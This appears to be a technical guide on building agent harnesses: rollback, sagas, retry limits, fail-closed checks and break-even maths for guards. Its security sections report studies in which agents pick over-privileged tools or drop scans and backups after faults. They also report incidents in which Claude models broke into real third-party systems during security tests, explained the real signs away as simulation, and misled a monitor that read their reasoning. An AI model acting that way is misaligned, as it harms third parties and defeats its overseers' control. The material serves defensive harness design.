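A failed task is easier to reverse if its effects haven't happened yet. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that delays an agent's effects until the harness has checked the whole task. The agent edits a separate copy of its files, called *shadow state*, and sees its own changes there. Emails and other outgoing actions wait in an *outbox*. At the end, the harness checks the changes and the outbox together. If they pass, it moves the files into the real workspace and releases the outgoing actions. If not, it discards both.

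In 15 trials covering five scripted failures, Cordon's rollback took a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and the task could resume correctly every time. Restoring files with Git took 10.99 milliseconds, but the task couldn't resume correctly in any trial because new files that Git wasn't tracking were left behind. A stricter Git reset that also deleted those files worked in 12 trials. It failed when the agent had changed file permissions, which an ordinary Git reset doesn't fully restore.

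Delaying effects slows tasks down. On 45 workflows with risky actions, the average task took 25.6 seconds without Cordon and 31.4 seconds with it when a reviewer approved every request. An outbox also can't hold an action if the next step needs its reply. For example, an agent can't put a booking reference in an email while the booking is still waiting in the outbox.

Cordon can't recall a message after releasing it. It keeps a recovery log of which messages are waiting and which have gone out, so that it doesn't send a message twice after a crash. If the log shows that a message was dispatched but not whether it arrived, Cordon marks it for review or compensation instead of resending it, unless an idempotency key provides evidence that the first attempt failed.

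### Compensating for completed steps

Database researchers developed the standard approach to compensation for transactions that last too long to keep other users waiting. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting such a transaction into shorter ones, T₁ to Tₙ, each with a compensating transaction Cᵢ. The system guarantees that one of two sequences happens:

T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

or

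T₁, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₁

In a saga, either every step completes, or the system runs compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order. Other users can see and act on the results of each step before the saga ends, so the compensating actions don't restore the original state. A refund, for instance, leaves two entries on the customer's statement and may not return the processing fee.

A harness can run a saga with the guards from earlier sections:

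```
def run_saga(steps):
    finished = []
    for step in steps:
        journal.save(step.id, step.undo)        # before the step runs
        if run_guarded(step) == DONE:
            finished.append(step)
            continue
        if step.effect() != ABSENT:             # partial or unknown
            return ASK
        for earlier in reversed(finished):
            if run_guarded(earlier.undo) != DONE:
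                return ASK
        return STOP
    return DONE
```

The compensating action needs its own guard because it can time out or fail like any other write. It also needs the identifier of the original effect, such as the charge number, which the harness should save as soon as it receives it. Some compensations also have a deadline, such as the end of a free cancellation period. The harness should record the deadline in the journal so that it doesn't let the deadline pass while retrying.

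The order of the steps determines how much damage a failure can do. Steps that are easy to reverse should come first, and the irreversible step should come last, after all the others have passed their checks.

### Recovering from a half-finished change

If a step has left a partial effect, the saga function asks a person how to proceed, because current agents recover poorly from this situation. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) paired each run that contained a fault with a fault-free run of the same task. It measured recovery only where the fault-free run had succeeded, so that an inability to do the task was not counted as a failure to recover.

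In the main experiment, the fault was a lost reply after the agent's change had taken effect. Two small models completed 83.5% of the fault-free runs but recovered from the fault in only 46.7% of those cases. Two stronger models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, completed 79.2% of the fault-free runs. When the harness repeated failed calls, they recovered in 21.5%. This low recovery rate reflects blind retries more than the models, since adding idempotency keys to every service raised it to 97.2%.

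A second experiment varied the moment of the fault in four workflows with several internal steps. It used the two stronger models.

| Recovery method | Before the change | Partway through | After the change, reply lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Retry with idempotency keys | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Retry with a local journal | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Check, then retry | 77% | 26% | 75% |

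The 26% comes entirely from one workflow, a cloud deployment. The check found that the new version was already running, so the harness skipped that part and switched the traffic over. In the other three workflows, recovery always failed:

- An interrupted Git operation left a lock file that blocked every later attempt, and the harness had no action for removing it.
- The check couldn't see the parts of an unfinished file upload, so the harness uploaded them again.
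- A database had created a table but not the matching catalogue entry.

A probe for a partial effect is of limited use without an action that completes or removes that effect. When writing a guard for a step with several parts, it helps to interrupt the step at each point in a test environment and write down how to recover from each resulting state.

UndoBench doesn't measure how well agents reverse their own work. Sah and colleagues left out checkpoints and sagas because the agents couldn't save the state of remote services and had no compensating actions. Agents' ability to choose and carry out compensating actions remains largely untested.

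### Limits on attempts

A limit should count repeated failures of the same kind, where the same condition fails with the same observed value. If a folder is still missing after one repair, the same repair will probably fail again, whereas a different error may be a sign of progress.

AgentRewind's experiments ended a run when five submissions in a row failed on the same requirement. Zhuang and colleagues then took 50 runs that had stopped this way, copied each one and gave the agent a fresh set of attempts. Agents that continued from the failed state completed 8% of them, and agents that could go back completed 30%. Five identical failures are thus strong evidence against continuing in place, and an agent working with real services should usually switch earlier. These rules seem sensible, although nobody appears to have tested them as a set:

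- **Look again** until the source's lag has passed, or until the deadline if the lag is unknown.
- **Repair or retry** once per observed value. If the value is unchanged, move to another fallback.
- **Replan or restore** at most twice for the same failed condition, and only with a note about what went wrong.
- **Compensate** until the service confirms the result or the deadline is near, provided that repeating the compensation is safe.
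- **Keep the counters outside the checkpoint.** Otherwise each rollback resets them, and the agent can go around the same loop forever.
- **Reserve time and money for cleaning up.** An agent that spends its last attempt on another retry can't cancel what it has already booked.

The run as a whole needs a limit too, such as the shared repair budget in *Bounded Loops*. The household benchmark ended a run after 30 failed actions or 1,000 actions in total. The importance check was worth running there partly because it avoided pointless attempts, and the share of runs that hit the failure limit fell from 8% to 6%.

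### Asking a person and stopping

A failure should go to a person immediately if the harness doesn't know the outcome of a harmful action and can't safely repeat it. The same applies if a compensation fails, because the environment is then in a state that neither the plan nor its reversal covers. The agent should also ask when the available repair would change what the user requested, as with the apples and the lettuce.

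When an agent asks a person what to do, a useful question includes the failed condition, the observed value, the effects already in place, and the available options with their deadlines. If the agent only asks "The payment failed. What should I do?", the person has to investigate from the beginning. An approval should apply only to the action the person saw. Cordon ties each approval to a particular object, action, destination and time window, so an agent can't use permission for one message to send another.

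The agent also needs a default for when nobody answers. The default is usually to stop, but stopping partway through a change can do harm. A database migration that has copied half the records may be safer to finish than to abandon. For each step, the person who writes the guard should name the nearest state in which it is safe to stop. Before stopping, the harness should reach that state, release any locks and cancel temporary reservations. Its final report should list what it confirmed, what it reversed and what is still unknown.

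### A worked example

Suppose an agent has to book a hotel room, charge the customer $180 and email a confirmation. The hotel allows free cancellation until 18:00, and both the hotel and the payment service accept idempotency keys. The agent books first because cancelling is free, and sends the email last because nobody can unsend it.

| Step | Condition afterwards | If it fails | If it is unknown | Compensation |
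|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book | One new booking, with the right guest and dates | Try the next hotel on the customer's list | Resend with the same key, then ask an operator | Cancel the booking |
| Charge | One new charge of $180 for this booking | Ask the customer for another card | Resend with the same key, then ask an operator | Refund the charge |
| Notify | One email to the right address, with the booking number | Correct the address or ask staff to phone | Check the sent folder, then ask staff to phone | Send a correction |

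At 14:00 the booking succeeds, but the charge times out. The chain then runs as follows:

1. **Settle the outcome.** The harness resends the charge with the same key. The service replies that the bank declined the card, so the verdict is "fails".
2. **Correct the belief.** The harness tells the model that the bank declined the card, that no charge exists and that the booking is still active. Without the last fact, a new plan might book a second room.
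3. **Ask.** Another attempt with the same card is unlikely to help. The agent asks the customer for a different card by 17:30, which leaves half an hour to cancel.
4. **Continue if the customer answers.** The harness checks that the booking is still active and charges the new card. It uses a new key because this is a new charge.
5. **Compensate if nobody answers.** At 17:30 the harness cancels the booking and checks that the hotel lists it as cancelled. If the cancellation times out, the harness can send it again, since cancelling the same booking twice has no further effect.
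6. **Stop.** The agent reports that there is no booking and no charge, and that the customer still needs to provide a card.

If the payment service had never answered in the first step, the harness should not charge another card or cancel the room by itself. The original charge might still go through, and the customer would then pay twice or pay for a cancelled room. An operator has to settle the charge with the payment company, and the harness should mention the 18:00 deadline when it asks the operator to do so.

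A failed email calls for a different response from a failed charge. By the time the email is sent, the customer has already booked and paid for the room, so undoing both steps would do more harm than the missing message. The notification should therefore run after the saga has finished, with its own fallbacks, and its failure should not reverse the earlier steps.

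## Keeping fallback actions within security limits

Suppose an agent has to scan a report for confidential data and then upload it to a partner's server. The scanning service is down, so the agent switches to a second upload tool that works without a scan. The report arrives intact, so a postcondition on the upload would hold, even though the agent skipped the scan needed to make the upload safe.

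Recovery is risky because the original plan included the scan, but the new one may include only the steps the model thinks it needs to finish the task. The fallback may also use more authority than the step it replaces.

### Wider permissions after a failure

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested eleven models on 544 tasks. Each task came with six tools, any of which could do the job. Three were ordinary, and the other three had wider permissions or bypassed safeguards. For example, an agent could change an employee's manager through the HR system or by writing directly to the database, which skips the HR system's validation. The first call to each ordinary tool returned a temporary error.

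Six of the models chose a riskier tool in more than 30% of tasks when they had not yet tried every ordinary one. GPT-5.2 did so in only 53 tasks, mostly after ordinary tools had failed: 5 times at the start, 13 times after one failure, and 35 times after two.

In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) ran the same tasks on three small models with and without initial failures in the ordinary tools. Qwen3-8B used a riskier tool in 8.1% of tasks when everything worked and 70.4% when the ordinary tools failed at first. On most models, adding each tool's privilege level to its description mainly delayed the problem, since the agent tried all three ordinary tools once and then used a riskier one. Adding the levels worked better when combined with an instruction to retry at the same privilege level first.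 With both, Qwen3.5-397B completed 51.1% of tasks without a riskier tool, up from 18.8%, but it still used one in 39.3%.

Labels and instructions take little work and are worth adding, but the harness should also define in advance which tools a fallback may use. If an error is temporary, the harness can often retry the call itself, so the model doesn't have to look for an alternative.

### Carrying security conditions over to the new plan

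In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) studied what agents do when a protective step fails. Their twelve tasks involved changing files after making a backup, uploading files after a scan and an authorisation check, and querying databases after validating access. They ran seven models 756 times in all, with no faults, random faults, or faults aimed at the protective service. They judged each run by the actual files, uploads and queries.

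Among runs that ended normally, agents dropped a protection after a fault in 41 of 249 runs with targeted faults (16.5%) and 9 of 247 with random faults. In 39 of those 50 runs, the agent still completed the task, so checking only the final result would have missed the problem.

Agents also skipped a protection in 33.5% of runs without any fault, and only about a third of the losses in the targeted runs came after a fault. Every route to the sensitive action, including the original one, should therefore have a security condition.

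Telling the agent that a protection was missing didn't reliably stop it. In 68 of 1,296 follow-up runs, a verification tool correctly reported the problem and the agent continued without the protection.

The defence that Ma and colleagues propose, called Argus, keeps the security conditions outside the agent's plan. It attaches each condition, or *obligation*, to an effect such as an upload, whichever tool the agent uses. It works in three stages:

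1. **Carry the obligations over.** Before an action a in state s, Argus looks up the obligations O(a, s) in a contract that the operator wrote. It then lists the ones without valid evidence:

   outstanding = {o in O(a, s) : no valid evidence for o in state s}

If the scanner fails after the authorisation check has passed, the authorisation still counts and the scan remains outstanding. Evidence of a scan applies only to the exact contents and destination, so the file needs a new scan if it is edited. Argus tests a proposed file or upload plan on copies of the files and evidence. If a task requires a backup, for example, the plan passes only if it copies the file before editing it. Argus gives an approved plan a single-use identifier tied to the contract and the state at that moment. If the state has changed by the time the plan is executed, Argus rejects the plan and the agent has to resubmit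 it. Otherwise, Argus tests the obligations again immediately before each effect, which shortens the time between check and action.

In a payment example, a fee rose from 20 to 21 after approval. The new fee was still within the limit, but Argus required a new approval because the old one covered a different payment.

The main test of Argus had 864 runs with four models. In half of them, the first three calls to the protective service failed. Agents without the defence lost a protection 97 times, and agents with it never did in 576 runs. That zero follows largely from the design, because Argus blocks exactly the actions that would count as a loss. The completion rates are more informative. These are the figures for runs with service failures:

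| Model | No defence | Blocking only | Blocking with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Plus | Completed 30 of 36, only 7 safely | Not given | Slightly better than blocking |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Completed 36 of 36, only 19 safely | Nearly all completed safely | Little room to improve |
| GPT-4o mini | Lost a protection in 57.1% | 9 of 35 completed safely | 21 of 33 completed safely |
| DeepSeek Flash | Not given | 28 of 36 completed safely | 35 of 35 completed safely |

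The agent received guidance on how to satisfy the missing condition, such as with an equivalent access check. All three versions offered the same recovery tools. Agents got approval for only 23 plans and ran 21 of them, so testing whole plans can't explain most of the gain. A team could reasonably start with a check at each sensitive action and a helpful error message, and add plan testing later.

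The only drawback Ma and colleagues measured was lost task completion, and they reported no figures for time or tokens. Argus also protects only the operations that pass through it. If an agent reaches the partner's server through an unregistered tool, the upload check doesn't run.

Permissions can change during a recovery too. In 112 scripted cases, the operator's authorisation had expired, changed or become impossible to confirm before the final operation. A version of Argus that relied on the earlier authorisation allowed all 112 operations, and one that checked the current authorisation rejected all of them.

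### Checks that read untrusted data

A probe is only as reliable as the source it reads. Zhang designed Agent libOS assuming that an attacker may control repository files, web pages, tool results and replies from remote services. If a guard relies on one of these, the attacker may be able to make an unsafe step pass. They may also be able to make a safe step fail, which helps them if the fallback is less protected than the original step.

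A check that carries weight should therefore read from a source the attacker can't write to:

| Condition | Source an outsider may control | Better source |
|---|---|---|
| The customer has paid | A receipt attached to an email | The company's own payment account |
| The file has passed a scan | A note inside the file | The scanner's record for those exact contents |
| The recipient may have the file | A message from the recipient | The operator's list of approved recipients |
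| A tool has low privileges | The tool provider's description | A label that the operator assigned |

Agent libOS includes a general rule for this. Each piece of data has an integrity level, and each operation has a minimum:

integrity(data) ≥ minimum integrity(operation)

Text from a web page has low integrity, and permission to send confidential data somewhere doesn't make the text more trustworthy. The same rule would suit guards, so a check before a payment would accept only evidence trustworthy enough for payments. A check that combines several sources would be only as trustworthy as the least trustworthy one.

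Sometimes the only source is untrusted. A probe can confirm what price a seller's page displays, but not whether the seller will honour it. In such cases, the harness can add a limit from a trusted source, such as the most the user agreed to spend.

### A false assumption about the whole environment

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models entered real organisations' systems during security tests. In each test, a model had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. None of the prompts specified which systems were in scope.

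Two of the incidents began with an ordinary failure. An internal research model lost its target when the machine shut down after 24 hours, and the model ended up on the public internet while looking for the target. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abort the task, but the abort command didn't work. It tried to give up seven more times during the run, and broke into a third party's machine.

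All four models came across signs that the systems were real or unrelated to the test:

| Model | What it observed | How it explained this |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Real domain names, bot protection on a public software registry, and scanners installing the malicious package it had published | A very detailed simulation with scripted scanners |
| Internal research model | Genuine security certificates | A sealed replica of the internet, with targets for other contestants |
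| Claude Opus 4.7 | A live website with real users | A real company that was part of the exercise, because it was reachable and had nearly the same name as the fictional target |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Machines that it briefly thought might be unrelated | Part of the exercise |

The models recognised evidence that the system was real more often outside the incident than during it. When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw the tool results one at a time, they judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such signs in its reasoning for only 1% of its actions. For the research model, the figures were 66% and 31% over the period when it was considering whether the system was real.

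Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) described the models as believing they were in a simulation. The September assessment no longer makes this claim with confidence, because a model's stated reasoning may not reflect what it believes. The assessment attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness, as well as the faulty setup.

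The stated reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's monitoring systems, which flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when it could not. This supports withholding the agent's reasoning from any model that judges its actions.

Anthropic then re-ran parts of the incidents with edited transcripts, and several results bear on how to write a fallback:

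- **Hints had little effect.** Stronger signs of a real system raised the share of re-runs in which Mythos 5 said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it acted about as often.
- **A plain statement worked better.** When a tool result stated that the host was live on the public internet, the model never continued by the original route. In 22% of re-runs it looked for a simulated alternative.
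- **Reminders wore off.** A reminder of the task's scope stopped the model in 90% of re-runs when it came last in the context, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier.
- **A way out helped.** When the instructions let the research model end an impossible task without a penalty, it did so in every re-run within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

So a harness should test the abort command before a run starts, and it should enforce the scope itself instead of relying on reminders.

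### What a network check could have caught

Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. A harness check on network scope could probably have caught the false assumption in all four. Before the run, the harness would try to reach a known outside address and continue only if the attempt failed. During the run, a firewall would block every connection to addresses not on an approved list.

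A probe from the agent's own machine would have detected the problem in the Opus 4.7 incident, where that machine had direct internet access. It might have missed the others, because the research model and Opus 4.6 reached the internet through other machines in the exercise, and Mythos 5 used credentials it found in the exercise. The approved list would also need exact addresses, because a list of company names could have allowed access to the real company that resembled the fictional one.

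A network check cannot establish whether an action on a permitted system is authorised or reckless. It also wouldn't help where outside access is intentional. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another incident, reported by the UK AI Security Institute, in which testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions.

Newer models behave better but still need such limits. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. An automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed environment.

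### When the check itself breaks

If a check crashes or times out, the harness can *fail closed* (withhold the step) or *fail open* (go ahead with it). Failing open is often an accident. Weng and colleagues found that fail-open handling accounted for 44% of the cases where a program's code contradicted an expected constraint.

Security is the main argument for failing closed. If the harness fails open, anyone who can make the scanning service unavailable can switch off the scan. If it fails closed, the same person can stop the agent, but a halted upload usually does less harm than a leaked report.

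The main argument for failing open is that stopping has drawbacks too. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tests a guard that withholds any count it can't verify. In runs with a silent fault, wrong answers fell from 74.0% to 1.7%, but correct ones also fell from 16.4% to 2.4%, because the agent mostly replied that it couldn't determine the count. Accuracy in runs without a fault stayed at 84.9%.

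Refusing one action can also block every later action that depends on it. In a medical test in *LEANGUARD* (2026), a guard refused to let the agent register a patient, and most of the later calls failed because the patient didn't exist in the system.

A rough rule is to stop if

q · cost of an unsafe step > (1 − q) · cost of stopping

where q is the probability that the step is unsafe, given that the check has broken. If q is 1%, an unsafe payment costs $2,000 and a delay costs $5, the two sides are $20 and about $5, so the harness should stop. If an attacker may have caused the breakdown, q is much higher than the ordinary error rate.

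Stopping can be dangerous when the agent controls something already running. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a safety gate for robots, fails closed for ordinary actions, but a separate, narrow policy keeps a few emergency actions available, such as stopping motion, releasing dangerous force and asking a person for help. *Agentic AI-RAN* (2026) describes a mobile network controller that keeps running the last validated plan if the language model times out, because switching the network off would be worse.

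| Type of step | If the check breaks |
|---|---|
| Irreversible, or sends data to outsiders | Stop and ask a person |
| Reversible, with no outside effects | Continue, record the gap, and check before anything depends on the result |
| Reads a value that a later decision needs | Try another trusted source, or mark the value as unverified |
| Keeps a running system stable | Continue with the last validated settings |
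| Moves the system to a safer state | Allow it under a separate, simpler check |

The simpler check in the last row should not depend on the same service as the check that broke, or the emergency action will fail too.

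## Measuring when guards help and when they do harm

When a check fails, the fallback may rescue a run that was going to fail, but it may also derail a run that was going to succeed. An average success rate hides this, because 20 rescued runs and 20 derailed ones cancel out. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, therefore ran the same tasks with and without an intervention and compared the outcomes task by task. In one comparison, an agent answered 58 of 100 questions correctly by itself and 54 with the intervention:

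| | Failed with it | Succeeded with it |
|---|---|---|
| Failed without it | 35 | 7 |
| Succeeded without it | 11 | 47 |

The intervention recovered 7 of the 42 failures, so the recovery rate r is 17%. It disrupted 11 of the 58 successes, so the disruption rate d is 19%. If p is the failure rate without the intervention, then

change in success = p · r − (1 − p) · d

Here that is 0.42 · 0.17 − 0.58 · 0.19, or a loss of 4 points. The intervention helps only if p · r is larger than (1 − p) · d. Adding p · d to both sides and dividing by r + d gives the break-even condition:

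p > d / (r + d)

In this example the threshold is 53%, so the agent would have to fail more than half the time before the intervention paid off.

The condition is hardest to meet for good agents. If an agent fails 5% of the time and a guard recovers half of those failures, the gain is 2.5 percentage points, and a disruption rate of 2.6% cancels it.

### An accurate critic that lowered success

The intervention in that example came from a *critic*, a small model that Vasudev and colleagues trained to predict whether an agent would fail. The critic was accurate, with an AUROC of 0.94, meaning it gave a step from a failing run a higher risk score than a step from a successful run 94% of the time. When the predicted risk passed 60%, the harness either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or left the action in place and added a warning. The team tested both methods with and without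 a correction for the critic's overconfidence, for a total of four settings.

| Tasks | Agent's model | Success without the critic | Success with it, across settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA (questions that combine several facts) | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7–54.7% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7–70.3% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7–38.5% |
| GAIA (research and tool use) | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 8.9–14.5% |
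| | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3–31.1% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2–16.7% |
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9–8.6% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4–15.8% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3–16.6% |

Even in the best setting for each model, the change on HotPotQA ranged from 0 to −26 points. The largest gain was 2.8 points, for Qwen-3-8B on ALFWorld, and the team treats it more as evidence of the effect's direction than of its size. None of the three models is among today's strongest, so these figures are weak evidence of how much a current model would lose.

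All the disruptions came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent already had the right answer. Asked which star of "Roseanne" is in "Scream 2", one agent had the answer immediately. The critic objected, so the agent started searching. The critic then objected to the search, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. MiniMax-M2.1 gave no answer in 3.3% of HotPotQA runs without the critic and in 46.1% with it.

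A better critic would not have changed much. On HotPotQA, intervening only in runs that were going to fail would have gained 4 to 8 points. Qwen-3-8B succeeded 49% of the time when interrupted at random as often as the critic interrupted it, compared with 51% when the critic chose the moments. Most of the harm therefore came from the interruption rather than from bad timing.

ALFWorld was the one case where the condition favoured intervention. In a pilot on 50 tasks, Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of the time, with r = 12% and d = 56%:

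threshold = 0.56 / (0.12 + 0.56) ≈ 82%

change = 0.89 · 0.12 − 0.11 · 0.56 ≈ +4.5 points

The failure rate was above the threshold, and the full test on 202 tasks showed a gain, but this matched the pilot result only in direction. Undoing actions, which did best in the pilot, gained 1.1 or 2.1 points in the full test, depending on the setting.

The rates may also fail to transfer between tasks. The paper's pooled counts for GLM-4.7 on HotPotQA and GAIA show 58 recoveries and 13 disruptions, which would be a clear gain, but the model's success rate didn't rise on either benchmark. A team should measure r and d on its own agent and tasks instead of relying on published values.

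### The same run with and without a fresh look

Two runs of the same task can end differently by chance, as Kraishan's fault-free runs did, so some apparent recoveries and disruptions are unrelated to the intervention. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, avoided most of this noise by branching a single run. Their agent used Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, to work on ALFWorld tasks. A quarter of the way through, the harness showed the agent either the current observation or one from two actions earlier. From that point, one branch continued as usual, while the other made a *refresh*, an extra `look` action that added the current observation to the context.

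These are the results for an immediate refresh on 106 tasks:

| Observation before the refresh | Rescued | Harmed | Change in success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 2 | 6 | −3.8 points |
| Outdated | 17 | 10 | +6.6 points |

Neither change is clearly different from zero, and in a second group of 100 tasks the changes were 0 and +4 points. The counts are more informative than the averages. Ten runs failed after the agent received correct updates to outdated information, but would have succeeded without the updates.

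The timing of the refresh also mattered. On 93 tasks that the agent could complete without interference, refreshing immediately after an outdated observation raised success by 7.5 points. Refreshing one action later raised it by 11.8 points, rescuing 15 runs and harming 4. When the observation had been correct, refreshing lowered success by 6.5 points at either time.

Xiao and colleagues then trained a simple statistical model to decide when to refresh. It estimated whether the agent had received a wrong observation, and how likely the run was to succeed with and without a refresh. In 300 test runs on 75 new tasks, this selective policy rescued 11 runs and harmed 2, raising success from 70.33% to 73.33%. It refreshed in 16% of runs and never when the observation was correct. A simpler policy that only checked for wrong observations refreshed about as often, rescuing 6 runs and harming none.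 The test was too small to establish which policy is better.

In one control experiment, the harness made the same `look` call but hid the result from the agent. This rescued eight of the ten runs that a full refresh rescued. New information did not cause those eight recoveries, and the extra step alone may have been enough to change what the agent did next. When nothing was wrong, the hidden refresh lowered success by 6 points, and asking the agent to reconsider its plan lowered it by 15.

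A harness should therefore run its probes outside the agent's conversation and add nothing to the context when the verdict is "holds". If the verdict is "fails", the harness should probe again before telling the model anything.

### How far this applies to exact checks

The break-even condition is arithmetic, so it applies to any intervention. The measured rates apply less well to a coded check of a stated fact. A critic predicts that a run is going badly and can interrupt one in which nothing is wrong, whereas a correct check that a folder exists fires only if the folder is missing. The risk after a check fires still applies, because the model has to handle the interruption in either case.

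Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested exact checks on 50 airline customer-service tasks. The booking tools carry out any well-formed request, even if the airline's policy forbids it. Before each write, up to four small functions checked the request against the database and the policy. If the request broke a rule, they blocked it and gave a reason. GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and from 30.8% to 43.1% in a repeat with new random seeds. The share of tasks it completed in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, though nobody has repeated that test.

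The gain came mostly from the 26 tasks where a check blocked something. GPT-4o mini's success rose by 19 points on those tasks. It rose by 5 points on the other 24, but that smaller rise could be chance. Comparing the two groups is a useful test for any guard, since a guard can't have caused a gain on tasks where it never blocked anything.

The checks varied greatly in quality. Reddy and colleagues counted a block as correct if the reference solution also avoided the blocked write, and they measured what happened to success when they removed one check from a set of five:

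| Check | Blocks | Correct | Change in success after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking is eligible for cancellation | 161 | 100% | −2 points |
| Agent has read the record before writing | 90 | 78% | +3 points |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 5% | +3 points |
| Basic economy rules | 18 | 83% | +6 points |
| Passenger count stays the same | 9 | 100% | +4 points |

By this measure, only the first check was worth keeping. The baggage check was wrong in 40 of its 42 blocks. The passenger check was always right, but the agent succeeded more often without it. Changes this small may be noise, but an accurate check can fail to help if the agent can't find another way to proceed. On one task, the agent kept triggering the same block and failed all five attempts.

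How the harness uses a check can matter as much as the check itself. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* tests a guard called SilentGuard on questions such as how many samples in a catalogue meet several conditions. It relies on an identity: the number of female mouse samples plus the number of mouse samples that aren't female must equal the number of mouse samples. If the catalogue ignores one of the conditions, the sums don't match. Three GPT-5.6 models gave these average results:

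| Use of the check | Wrong answers when the catalogue was faulty | Correct answers when it worked |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 70% | 92% |
| The model runs the check itself | 5% | 20% |
| The harness runs it and warns the model | 43% | 72% |
| The harness runs it and withholds a failed result | 0.5% | 98% |

Leaving the decision to the model caused heavy losses even when nothing was wrong, even though these models are much stronger than the ones in the two studies of critics and refreshes. The losses disappeared when the harness, rather than the model, acted on the verdict. For exact checks, the evidence favours having the harness enforce the verdict over giving it to the model as advice.

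Even an exact check depends on assumptions. If some mouse samples have no recorded sex, a catalogue may count them in neither group, so the male and female counts won't add up to the total even though the answer is right. The check can also fail on a right answer if live totals change between two queries.

### How false alarms add up

By the formula used earlier to explain why the list of guards has to be short, 40 checks with a 1% false-alarm rate each give this chance of at least one false alarm in a run:

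1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%

To keep that chance below 5%, each check needs a false-alarm rate of about 0.13%, or one in 780. If a check has raised no false alarms in n healthy cases, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/n, so showing that the rate is as low as 0.13% takes about 2,300 healthy cases without a false alarm.

The 33% figure holds only if false alarms are independent. In practice they often occur together, for instance when a service changes its date format and every check that reads a date fails at once. The false alarms then fall in fewer runs, with several in each.

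A false alarm does harm only if the fallback makes the run fail. If one false alarm in five does this, the 40 checks turn about 8% of otherwise successful runs into failures.

### A break-even rule for one guard

The same reasoning gives a rule for deciding whether a single guard is worthwhile. It needs five rates, with r and d now counted per alarm instead of per run:

- **v**, the deviation rate: the share of runs in which the step goes wrong in a way that will make the run fail
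- **h**, the detection rate: the share of those deviations that the check catches
- **r**, the recovery rate: the share of caught deviations that the fallback repairs well enough for the run to succeed
- **a**, the false-alarm rate: the share of the remaining runs in which the check fires
- **d**, the disruption rate: the share of false alarms that turn a success into a failure

The guard raises the success rate if

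v · h · r > (1 − v) · a · d

or, solved for the deviation rate,

v > a · d / (h · r + a · d)

Suppose the check catches 80% of deviations, the fallback repairs half of those, and one in five false alarms derails the run. With a 1% false-alarm rate, the guard saves as many runs as it derails when the step deviates in about 0.5% of runs. The table shows what happens at deviation rates above and below that.

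| Deviation rate | False-alarm rate | Recovered per 1,000 runs | Disrupted per 1,000 runs | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 8.0 | 2.0 | +6.0 |
| 0.2% | 1% | 0.8 | 2.0 | −1.2 |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.8 | 0.2 | +0.6 |

The last row could be the same guard with a second, silent probe that clears nine out of ten false alarms. Adding such a probe is often the easiest way to improve a guard, because it lowers *a* without changing the agent.

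For this calculation, an alarm about a mistake the agent would have fixed itself counts as a false alarm, because the run would have succeeded anyway. Such mistakes are common. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) found that agents operating websites and desktop programs recovered without help from 725 of 1,403 errors (52%). The median recovery took two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks. Shan and colleagues found that 32% of coding agents' successful runs contained at least one call based on a false assumption.

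If a mistake is harmless for a step or two, the guard can wait and check again before it interferes, but not when the next step is a payment or a deletion. Duan and colleagues also trained a model to predict which errors agents would fix. It was moderately accurate, but they never tested whether acting on its predictions helped.

The recovery rate, r, deserves as much scepticism as the detection rate. If r is close to zero, a guard can barely raise the success rate, however high its detection rate is.

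### Guards that prevent harm without saving the run

The rule above treats every failure as equally bad, which is wrong for a guard on a payment. Stopping a wrong payment may leave the task unfinished, so r is zero, but it saves the money. For such a guard, the comparison should be in costs. If L is the cost of an undetected error and s is the cost of stopping to ask someone, the guard is worthwhile if

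v · h · (L − s) > (1 − v) · a · s

Suppose an agent pays the wrong amount on one in 500 invoices, and each error costs $2,000. A guard that catches 80% of these errors, raises false alarms on 1% of correct payments and costs $5 each time it asks a question saves about $3,190 per 1,000 runs and wastes about $50 on false alarms. It would still be worth having with a false-alarm rate of 20%.

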